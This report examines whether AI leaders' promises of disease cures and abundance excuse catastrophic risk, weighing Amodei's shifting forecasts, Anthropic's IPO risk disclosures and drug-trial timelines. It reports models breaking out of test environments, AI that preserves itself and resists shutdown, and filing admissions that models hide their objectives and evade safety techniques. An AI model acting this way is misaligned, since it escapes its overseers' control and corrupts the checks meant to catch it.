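# The argument that AI's promised benefits are used to excuse reckless risk

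## The charge against AI's promised benefits, and the terms it uses

The people who run the leading artificial intelligence companies say that advanced AI will end most major diseases, let people live much longer, and make everyone wealthy. Several of them also say that it might kill everybody. When asked why they keep building it, they give these benefits as a large part of the reason. Critics call this an excuse. They argue that the promises are exaggerated or impossible to check, enrich the people who make them, and make a gamble with other people's lives look like a public service.

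In this report, a benefit claim is a forecast that advanced AI will bring a very large good. A promoter uses benefit claims to support rapid AI development, and a critic disputes the claims or their use for this purpose. The developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems and the people who run those companies.

### Why some of AI's builders fear it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) summarizes the case for fearing it. A machine could in principle be far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world, since evolution has probably not reached the upper limit of intelligence and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain. People may build such a machine fairly soon, though Häggström concedes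 that the timing is much more debatable. Unless its makers manage to give it goals that suit humans, it may acquire other goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

Researchers call AI misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Great intelligence seems compatible with almost any goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips, and almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gather resources and keep itself running. That puts it at odds with people who need the resources or want to switch it off, even if it doesn't hate anyone. It would not need a robot body, since AI agents already use tools over the internet, and Häggström points out that an AI could also persuade humans to do its physical work.

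In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Associated Press, *'Gambling with our lives'*, Fortune, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two of endangering everyone by racing toward superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

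That figure is one man's judgment, but others share his concern. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance that AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control from humans.

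### Five claims in one

The complaint that AI's benefits excuse its risks sounds like a single accusation. It contains five, and few critics believe all of them.

1. The promises are inflated. AI will do less than its promoters say, or do it later.
2. The promises are too speculative to test.
3. The promises serve the people who make them.
4. Promoters use the promises to justify a catastrophic risk.
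5. Other people bear that risk.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has pushed hard on the point about testing. It focuses on claims about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or beats humans at all kinds of tasks. AI Now Institute researchers call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". They observe that people who sold technical fixes in the past at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem. Their example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of data centers because he said AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. Nobody can test that claim until after the emissions have been released.

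Some promises are easier to check than others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. By 2036 it will be clear whether that has happened, though because he wrote "could", he won't strictly have been wrong if it hasn't.

It is also hard to call a promise both inflated and untestable. Saying that a forecast is too high requires some idea of the right figure. If nobody can check the forecast, the most a critic can say is that nobody should rely on it yet. Calling the promises inflated conflicts even more with the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. If he is right, they cannot deliver the grandest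 promises, but the main reason to think they might kill everyone also disappears, leaving only whatever harm they do while pursuing superintelligence.

A developer's self-interest proves less about his forecasts than critics tend to suppose. When he forecasts the benefits of AI, he has a conflict of interest, because others trust his judgment and he gains if the forecast is favorable. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but the forecast may still be right. A drug company has the same conflict when it reports on its own vaccine, and some vaccines work very well.

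A promise can even be sincere and true and still fail to license the risk. Häggström asks his readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver proposes to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, at a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The driver is not lying about the five minutes or exaggerating them, and anyone with a watch could check. The passengers should still refuse. (He does at least ask them. Häggström notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned.)

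Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, take this position on AI. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but they deny that rushing is a way to get the benefits.

### When a risk is reckless

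Both sides use the word "reckless". Amodei writes that building AI too fast is reckless, and in the same sentence warns that not building it deprives humanity of benefits. Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for US state criminal statutes, a person acts recklessly if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and the disregard is a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation. This definition is useful even to people who don't think developers are criminals, because it breaks the accusation into parts they can argue about one at a time.

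The word "consciously" separates recklessness from negligence, in which a person should have noticed the risk but did not. The heads of AI companies cannot plausibly plead ignorance. Häggström recalls that in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. A risk that high is also substantial, although Newport would presumably dispute the estimate.

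The benefits bear on the remaining term, "unjustifiable". The Code's drafters gave an example in 1955, which the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reproduces. A surgeon performs an operation that he knows will very likely kill the patient, but he reasonably thinks that the patient has no safer chance. He is not reckless, despite knowingly taking an enormous risk, because he is trying to save the patient.

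The same test gives a different result for Häggström's taxi, because saving five minutes doesn't justify the risk. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, though, saving five minutes might be worth a 1% risk. A promoter who says that AI will cure cancer is in effect claiming that the world faces a similar emergency, so it matters a great deal whether that is true.

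Whether a risk is reckless depends on more than the good it might do. The surgeon thinks that his patient has no safer option. If a gentler treatment offered the same prospects, the operation would look reckless however much good it might do. The patient who bears the risk is also the person who stands to gain, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the healthy along with the sick. The drafters conceded that any statement of the final value judgment begs the question, and they left that judgment to the jury.

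### Lying and its neighbors

Critics often say that promoters "don't really believe" what they promise, or that they are "fooling themselves", and treat the two charges as much the same. The first is a charge of lying, which would apply to a chief executive who announces that AI will cure most cancers within ten years but privately expects it to take forty.

Suppose instead that she sped up her company's work because a competitor was about to overtake it, and talks about cancer patients because that sounds better. This is rationalization, which means giving a respectable reason for a choice she made on other grounds, though she may fully believe the forecast.

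Motivated reasoning means handling evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants to reach. It happens earlier, while she is making up her mind. She searches a discouraging study of drug trials for flaws but accepts an encouraging one after reading the summary. An honest optimist would read both studies with the same care and would make the same forecast if she owned no shares, though she could still be wrong by decades.

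Evidence that promoters are sincere helps them less than it seems to, because it only counts against the charge of lying. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told the podcast Clearer Thinking that many AI leaders wrote about such prospects long before they were billionaires. That is decent evidence that they did not invent the story for investors. It does not rule out motivated reasoning, since someone can start with a sincere hope and later acquire a large financial incentive to keep it.

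Whether the benefits are a rationalization depends on what drives the race. Häggström warns that guessing at other people's psychology can be uncharitable, but he suggests four causes as informed conjecture: the thought that someone else will build the technology anyway, each company's belief that humanity is better off if it gets there first, a macho confidence that it can solve alignment in time, and short-term commercial incentives. He does not list curing disease. Even if the benefits are a pretext, however, they may also be a good reason to build the technology.

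### Three groups of critics

Häggström, Yudkowsky and Soares belong to a group that mainly fears extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares put their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that humanity would by default lose control of superhuman AI, with its survival at stake. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a standard AI textbook, says that governments are letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being. But Russell does not think the companies' leaders are villains. Tristan Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell believes each of them wants to disarm but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would throw its leader out.

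These critics take the promises seriously because they believe the technology is powerful, but they have difficulty showing how likely the disaster is. A reviewer in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

A second group regards superintelligence as a myth or a sales pitch. It includes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the philosopher Émile Torres, the sociologist Alex Hanna, the linguist Emily Bender and the AI Now Institute. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) describe AGI as a vague name for something that will somehow produce endless abundance, and as a convenient way for tech moguls to escape accountability while they collect billions. They mention a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI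 defined AGI by its ability to generate $100 billion in profit. James O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that companies cite hypothetical future benefits to excuse damage they are doing now, for instance through their energy use. Gebru and Torres trace the hopes for such benefits to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL.

Some of this group's technical doubts have held up poorly. In 2025 the AI Now Institute relied on a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to yield AGI. By September 2026 Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The group's argument about money and power does not depend on those doubts, and if anything it gets stronger when the technology works, because there is then more to own.

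Many of those who call superintelligence a sales pitch are at odds with those who warn of extinction, because they think the warnings are part of the pitch. Michael Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argues that the warnings advertise how powerful the product is. Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Torres's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares directly and dismisses their book as propaganda for the TESCREAL vision. Torres reads them as objecting only to building superintelligence soon, and they say more or less the same themselves.

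Alexander has a good answer to the theory that warnings about AI are marketing. Researchers with no company to promote give the same warnings, and Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. His answer doesn't address whether the promises of AI's benefits are marketing.

The remaining critics are scientists who dispute the medical timelines. They argue that a drug has to go through human trials, which take years however fast AI designed the molecule. Of the five claims, they need to make only the one that the benefits are inflated, and they can make it while hoping that AI does well and without holding any opinion about superintelligence.

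### The reply that delay costs lives

Promoters answer that critics focus on the risks and overlook the sick people AI could help. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that no one could have treated fifty years ago. If AI would bring such cures sooner, people it would have saved will die during any delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used this reasoning to calculate how much risk might be worth taking.

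Yudkowsky and Soares respond that building superintelligence sooner would not save the people who would die waiting for its cures, because it would kill them too. This argument works if catastrophe is nearly certain, as they believe, but it is much weaker if the risk is one in ten, because the sick might then get their cure nine times out of ten.

They have another argument that does not depend on such high odds. They say "now or never" is a false choice, because a superintelligence built later and more carefully could bring the same cures. The only benefit of speed is therefore having the technology sooner. For people who cannot wait, they recommend ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI tools for medicine, and preserving the brains of the dying in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Brain preservation is itself a speculative promise, but the other two raise the question the surgeon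 had to answer, whether the patient has a safer chance.

In his latest reply, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. Developers can change the odds, so he thinks the question is also how to build AI, not just whether to. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but he now wants the industry to slow down. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that this policy would delay the point of no return by 84 days if it is six model generations away.

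## What AI leaders have promised, and to whom

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, has made the bluntest version of the argument that delay leads to deaths. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that those AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He named car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. Four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had promised every child an infinitely patient AI tutor and called the development of AI a moral obligation.

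The charge that benefits are used to excuse a risk of extinction doesn't fit Andreessen well, because he denies the risk. He argued that AI is not alive and does not want anything, so it will not decide to kill anyone. The other leading promoters have acknowledged the risk. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk has put the chance of annihilation at 10 to 20 percent.

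In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on his personal blog in June 2025, Altman said he expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, and warned that whole classes of jobs would disappear along the way. He proposed solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in November 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). He predicted significant strides in treating disease over the next 12 to 18 months and said that AI could eventually make death a choice.

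Hassabis made his best-known promise in April 2025, when he told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, maybe within a decade or so. He has also sounded the least hurried of AI's promoters. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society.

Musk told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years and that money would eventually stop mattering. Two months later, at Davos, he said there would be enough robots and AI to satisfy every human need, though only in what he called the benign scenario.

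### Amodei's forecast of 2024

Amodei has set out his forecast in more detail than the others and has repeated it to very different audiences, so we can compare what he tells each one. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, was his attempt to describe how good a world with advanced AI could be. He explained that he had avoided the subject until then, partly because AI companies that talk about the benefits can seem like propagandists or seem to be distracting people from the dangers. He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", traders' slang for praising what you own.

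Amodei's central prediction was that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats his definition of powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and can direct experiments and control laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

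In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected AI to eliminate most cancer, though he allowed that some rare and difficult kinds might persist. He thought it would be possible to prevent Alzheimer's disease, but much harder to reverse the damage in people who already had it. He hoped for better treatments for heart disease and for ways to cure or prevent most mental illness. He was very skeptical that anyone could fit a hundred years of progress into one year.

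### The same forecast in 2026

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. On November 10 it released a video to persuade investors to buy the shares. In the video, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

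| Date | Text and audience | What AI does about disease | Conditions and hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Essay for general readers | A separate goal for each disease, within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | Powerful AI has to arrive; people have to deal with its risks; some cancers and existing brain damage may remain |
| January 2026 | Essay on AI's risks | AI "could contribute to enormous advances" in biology and neuroscience | Civilization gets through the risks; AI may advance more slowly than Amodei imagines |
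| September 2026 | Essay urging the industry to slow down | AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years | "Could" |
| October 2026 | Share-offering filing and founders' letter | AI brings cures for major diseases "within reach", "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's and others | "If managed well" |
| November 2026 | Video for investors | Four diseases become "relics of the past" in under a decade | "I think"; "if we do this right", said of a related promise |

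The condition that people must handle AI's risks has lasted better than the others. In 2024 Amodei wrote that the risks were the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future, and in the video he still said "if we do this right". But there he was describing a broader promise, an "age of miracles" in which humanity solves problems that have eluded it for millennia. He did not attach that condition to the forecast about the four diseases.

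A comparison in EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) shows that the restated promise merged four different medical goals into one and no longer treated the arrival of powerful AI as a separate condition. The restatement also changed "could" to "will", dropped the exception for stubborn cancers, and removed the distinction between preventing Alzheimer's and repairing a brain that already has it, which matters a good deal to anyone who has the disease now.

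How much the missing arrival date matters depends on when powerful AI comes. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if current trends continued for only another year or two, which means around mid-2027 to mid-2028. Adding the original five to ten years gives a finishing date between 2032 and 2038. "Less than a decade" from the video means before November 2036. The two forecasts can both be right, but only if powerful AI arrives roughly on schedule and biology doesn't then take the full ten years. The 2024 essay predicted what would follow powerful AI, whenever it arrived, but investors heard a forecast with a deadline, which fails if either step runs late.

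Six weeks before investors saw the timeline in the filing, Amodei had already written of "the next five to ten years" without tying them to the arrival of powerful AI. He did so in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that asked his own industry to slow down. The video added the unqualified "will be" and predicted the same outcome for four very different groups of illnesses.

It is unclear whether a disease is a relic of the past only when nobody gets it, like smallpox, or also when a few people still do, like scurvy. On the looser reading, the video promises little more for cancer than the 2024 essay did, but on the stricter one it promises something Amodei had explicitly declined to promise. Most listeners seem to have understood it in the stricter sense, including Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach, who called the timeline impossible.

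### The warning in the filing

Anthropic's October filing has a very different tone. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of "risk factors" out of 335. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, used 38 pages out of more than 250 for its risk factors.

Many of the risks in Anthropic's SEC filing are common ones, such as losing key staff. But Anthropic also tells investors that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also warns of systems that act harmfully "at scale without human intervention", either because their goals are misaligned or because they try to preserve themselves.

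*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) picks out some more specific admissions from the filing. Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and perform some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

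The filing is milder about the danger than Amodei himself, so it isn't simply a confession to set against the video's sales talk. He has given a figure of 10 to 25 percent, while Anthropic writes in the filing's key sentence that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes mostly about AI, complains about this sentence in particular in his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger quite a lot because it wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

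In the filing, Anthropic describes AI's benefits as cautiously as its risks. The founders' letter to investors, part of the filing, says that Claude, the company's AI model, has discovered a molecular machine. They write that it "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing", according to extracts in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026). Someone who read only the filing would hope for less from AI, and fear it less, than someone who had read Amodei's essays.

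### Law and salesmanship

US law explains much of the difference. A company that offers shares to the public has to describe the important risks of the investment. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers who lose money can sue if the registration statement, the document that Anthropic filed, contained a material falsehood or left out a required material fact. The company can be liable even if the mistake was honest. An unnecessary warning does the company little harm. Courts also tend to excuse a forecast that turns out wrong if specific warnings came with it. Lawyers therefore have much more reason to add a warning than to remove one.

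The same rules determine whose risks appear. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to the rest of us, and he wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. His complaint is fair, but it is mostly about this type of document. A risk factor describes how somebody might lose money on a share, so the end of humanity appears alongside bad publicity as something that could adversely affect the business.

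The video, by contrast, was a roadshow presentation, which companies and their bankers make to create demand for the shares. A forecast that cancer might mostly disappear if several conditions were met would not have done much to create that demand. The video came shortly before Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Trading began on November 19.

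The law still applies to what executives say on a roadshow, but less strictly. A roadshow video is not normally part of the registration statement. Buyers can sue if it misled them about something important, but the company has a defense if it took reasonable care. Judges also tend to dismiss vague optimism as talk that no sensible investor relies on.

Amodei's "I think" could matter here too. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about registration statements, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. It can be false if the speaker did not hold it, and it can mislead if the speaker left out important facts about its basis. Lower courts have since applied similar reasoning to other kinds of investor communication. A court would therefore ask a question close to the one critics ask about Amodei's sincerity.

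### What the contrast shows about sincerity

The contrast cannot show that Amodei was lying in either place. The two messages are compatible, since the same technology could cure cancer or kill everyone, and he has said for years that he believes both are possible. Similarly, a drug company's advertisement may show a man happily gardening while its leaflet mentions liver failure, and both may be accurate.

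Neither text is good evidence of what he privately believes. Anthropic had to disclose material risks and wanted to sell shares, so the filing's warning and the video's promise do little to prove that its leaders are worried or hopeful. Statements made under less pressure are more informative. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private. He was denouncing the company at the time, so he had no obvious reason to flatter it. His testimony is evidence that they are sincere about the danger, but he didn't say whether they expect to cure Alzheimer's by 2036.

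Amodei's hopeful statements include the 2024 essay, which he wrote two years before the share sale (though Anthropic was already raising money from private investors), and talks to his own staff. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report, describes essays, long memos and twice-monthly meetings that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Someone who invented his vision for investors would have little need to hold such meetings. But employees also have something to gain, and a chief executive has reasons to inspire them.

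The comparison does show that Amodei knew about the qualifications he left out, because he had written them. Each omission also made the forecast more attractive to a buyer. Salesmanship or motivated reasoning would produce that pattern, but there are more innocent explanations. People drop details when they turn a long essay into speech, even in a 42-minute video. Amodei may also have become more confident, given the acceleration he reported in September. That could justify an earlier date, but it is a weaker excuse for grouping the four diseases together, because faster AI does not by itself make it easier to restore dead brain cells.

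### Anthropic's reason for saying both

Anthropic's founders write in the letter that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good," and they say they founded the company in large part to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. On their account, the promise and the warning are about the same power, and leaving out either would mislead people.

They also admit that ordinary business incentives are not enough. AI has unusually large effects on people who neither buy nor sell it, and they write that encouraging the good effects and preventing the bad ones is "to some degree in tension" with the incentives of a for-profit company. They use this to argue for Anthropic's unusual structure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those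 of the people it affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders.

In the video, Amodei made the same point as a business case, saying that the company that gets the risks right will also have "the license to operate that society trusts". On that view, safety allows a company to deliver the cures and get paid for them. That view also makes the warnings useful for selling shares, which is the accusation in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a protest against Amodei's company signed by Steven Pinker, Nate Soares and others.

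The founders' explanation is coherent, and it would be odd to prefer a company that mentioned only the cures. But it depends on the condition "if managed well", which Anthropic doesn't control alone. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it can't. He also concludes that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but will put off most of the slowdown Amodei called for in September until the rest of the industry agrees to it.

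## How fast AI could end major diseases

Amodei's promise to investors can come true by November 2036 only if somebody finds treatments for all four diseases, shows that they work in people, and gets them to almost everyone who is ill. AI could do some of this very fast, but much of the work is waiting to see what happens to patients.

### From a biological idea to a treated patient

Researchers begin developing most new drugs by choosing a target, usually a protein that they think helps to cause the disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, then test the molecule on cells and animals to check that it is safe enough to give to people. Human trials have three phases: phase I mainly tests safety and dose, phase II looks for signs that the drug helps patients, and phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator, in the United States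 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

Successful drugs took about 10.5 years to get from phase I to approval between 2011 and 2020, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, found a median of 8.3 years for 405 drugs that the FDA approved in about the same period, with some taking under five years and others over twenty. Development has not sped up since. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median for 2025 at 10 years and attributes this to slow patient recruitment, long trials, and gaps between trials. Those gaps grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

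The earlier steps are harder to time. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of more than 13 years for the whole process, which leaves roughly three for finding the molecule and testing it in animals. This subtraction is crude because the figures come from different sets of drugs. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly allowed five and a half years for the same work and assumed that about two in three projects would fail before testing in humans. Neither estimate includes the research that led to the target. *Drug Discovery*, by the consultancy Alacrita, cites a Bentley University estimate that it takes about 30 years on average to get from a founding scientific discovery to an approved drug.

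Most drug candidates that enter human trials also fail. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, 47% of candidates passed phase I, 28% of those passed phase II, 55% of those passed phase III, and regulators approved 92% of the ones that remained. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall success rate of 6.7%, or about one in fifteen.

| Step | Typical time | Share that fails | What more intelligence could change |
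|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Up to decades of earlier research | Often unknown until phase II | A great deal, if the data exist |
| Finding a molecule, animal tests | 3 to 5½ years | About two in three | Design could take days; animals still need time to react |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 53% | Better prediction of side effects |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 72% | Better targets, so fewer failures |
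| Phase III | 3.3 years | 45% | Quicker recruitment, better trial design |
| Approval | 1.3 years | 8% | Quicker paperwork and review |
| Manufacture and uptake | Varies by country | About half never sell widely | Cheaper production; little effect on who pays |

AI could speed up drug development in two separate ways, by shortening the steps or by making fewer candidates fail. Filipova and colleagues found that 77% of failures had biological causes, such as a drug that was toxic or didn't work. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal experiments, so they have a stake in showing that animal tests predict human results badly, but nobody seriously disputes that most candidates fail. An AI that understood human biology well would prevent many of the biological failures, but researchers running a phase II trial would still have to wait just as long to see whether patients got better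 or worse.

A drug still has to reach patients after approval. *Patent to patient* explains that in England and Wales, a public body must judge a drug cost-effective before the National Health Service pays for it. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs from 2004 to 2011 and found that only 49% appeared on a list of the top 3,000 by sales within ten years. Many of the others were probably no great improvement on what doctors already had, and a real cure would presumably spread faster.

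### One drug on four timetables

Suppose a team chooses a target on January 1, 2027, and its first molecule works. At ordinary speed, the team needs three years in the laboratory, even on the shorter estimate, and then 10.5 years for trials and review.

If AI designed the molecule overnight and simulated the animal tests well enough for the FDA to accept the results, the first volunteer could take the drug that same January. The 10.5 years that follow the first dose would be no shorter.

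The third timetable also has faster trials. The HEALEY trial tests several drugs for the nerve disease ALS within one shared organization, and *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses the trial's data to estimate that a combined phase II and III takes 37 months. Running the two phases one after the other typically takes 6.7 years. The fourth timetable uses the development time of the fastest drug in Brown and colleagues' sample, the lung cancer treatment osimertinib, which took 984 days from first human trial to approval.

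| Timetable | First human trial | Approval | Against November 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed | January 2030 | Mid-2040 | Over 3 years late |
| Instant discovery | January 2027 | Mid-2037 | About 8 months late |
| Instant discovery, combined phases II and III | January 2027 | September 2033 | 3 years early |
| Instant discovery, osimertinib's speed | January 2027 | September 2029 | 7 years early |

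A ten-year forecast therefore depends on the speed of human trials. Even if AI eliminated the work of discovery, an average drug would still miss the forecast date and take longer than the five to ten years that Amodei allowed in 2024.

The dates in the table are also optimistic because they assume that the first candidate succeeds. With a success rate of 6.7%, a team would need to start 34 candidates at once to have a 90% chance of at least one success, even if their failures were independent. If all 34 rest on the same mistaken theory of the disease, they will all fail. The team may not learn that it chose the wrong target until it has phase II results. At ordinary trial speed, those results would come in late 2032 and a second drug would arrive in 2043. At osimertinib's speed, the team could make three attempts in a row before the deadline.

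Faster trials can also just deliver bad news sooner. The first four drugs in the HEALEY trial all missed their main goal.

One way around the problem is to rely on drugs that already exist. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that companies had 22,940 candidates in development at the start of 2026. Most of the treatments with the best chance of reaching patients by 2036 are among them, and AI might help by picking out the good ones or matching them to the right patients. But the forecast would then depend largely on molecules that researchers found before powerful AI existed.

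A single approved drug would not end cancer. Amodei himself writes that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* also puts the chance of approval for cancer drugs entering phase I at 4.7%, compared with 19.1% for drugs for blood disorders.

### What doctors and drug developers object to

David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, replied to Amodei's forecast the day after the video came out. He thought the outcome Amodei predicted would be amazing but was unlikely. He wrote that biology is still mostly unmapped and that randomized proof in humans takes longest, so he expects "steady and incremental" progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) collected his reply and many ruder ones in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*.

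Faster trials would answer Ricks's objection about trials, which the timetables illustrate. His objection about the blank map is more fundamental, because if nobody knows what causes a disease, faster trials will only rule out wrong guesses sooner. Rich Law, another critic Marcus quotes, says that data exist for less than 1% of biology. Law didn't explain how he arrived at that figure, but AI cannot replace missing measurements by reasoning.

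Like Karl Lauterbach, the cardiologist Eric Topol called the timeline impossible, but he added that he is very optimistic about what AI will do for health. He considers himself a "superfan" of Demis Hassabis, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. Topol had earlier objected that there is no precedent for new drugs changing everything in five or ten years, a remark Huffington (2026) repeats in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because Amodei is forecasting the effects of a technology that has no precedent either.

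Several others who objected also favor medical AI. Rod Wong, a doctor, called himself an "AI bull" who expects much shorter timelines, but he said nobody can skip steps such as mouse experiments, manufacturing and dealings with the FDA. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, thinks AI could realistically turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as they now do with HIV. That would be an enormous achievement, but it would not make cancer a relic of the past.

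Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the projections "complete BS". Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms that set out to analyze 10,000 compounds, and that none of them had independently produced a viable drug. This is good evidence about those firms' tools, but weaker evidence about the far more capable AI on which Amodei bases his forecast.

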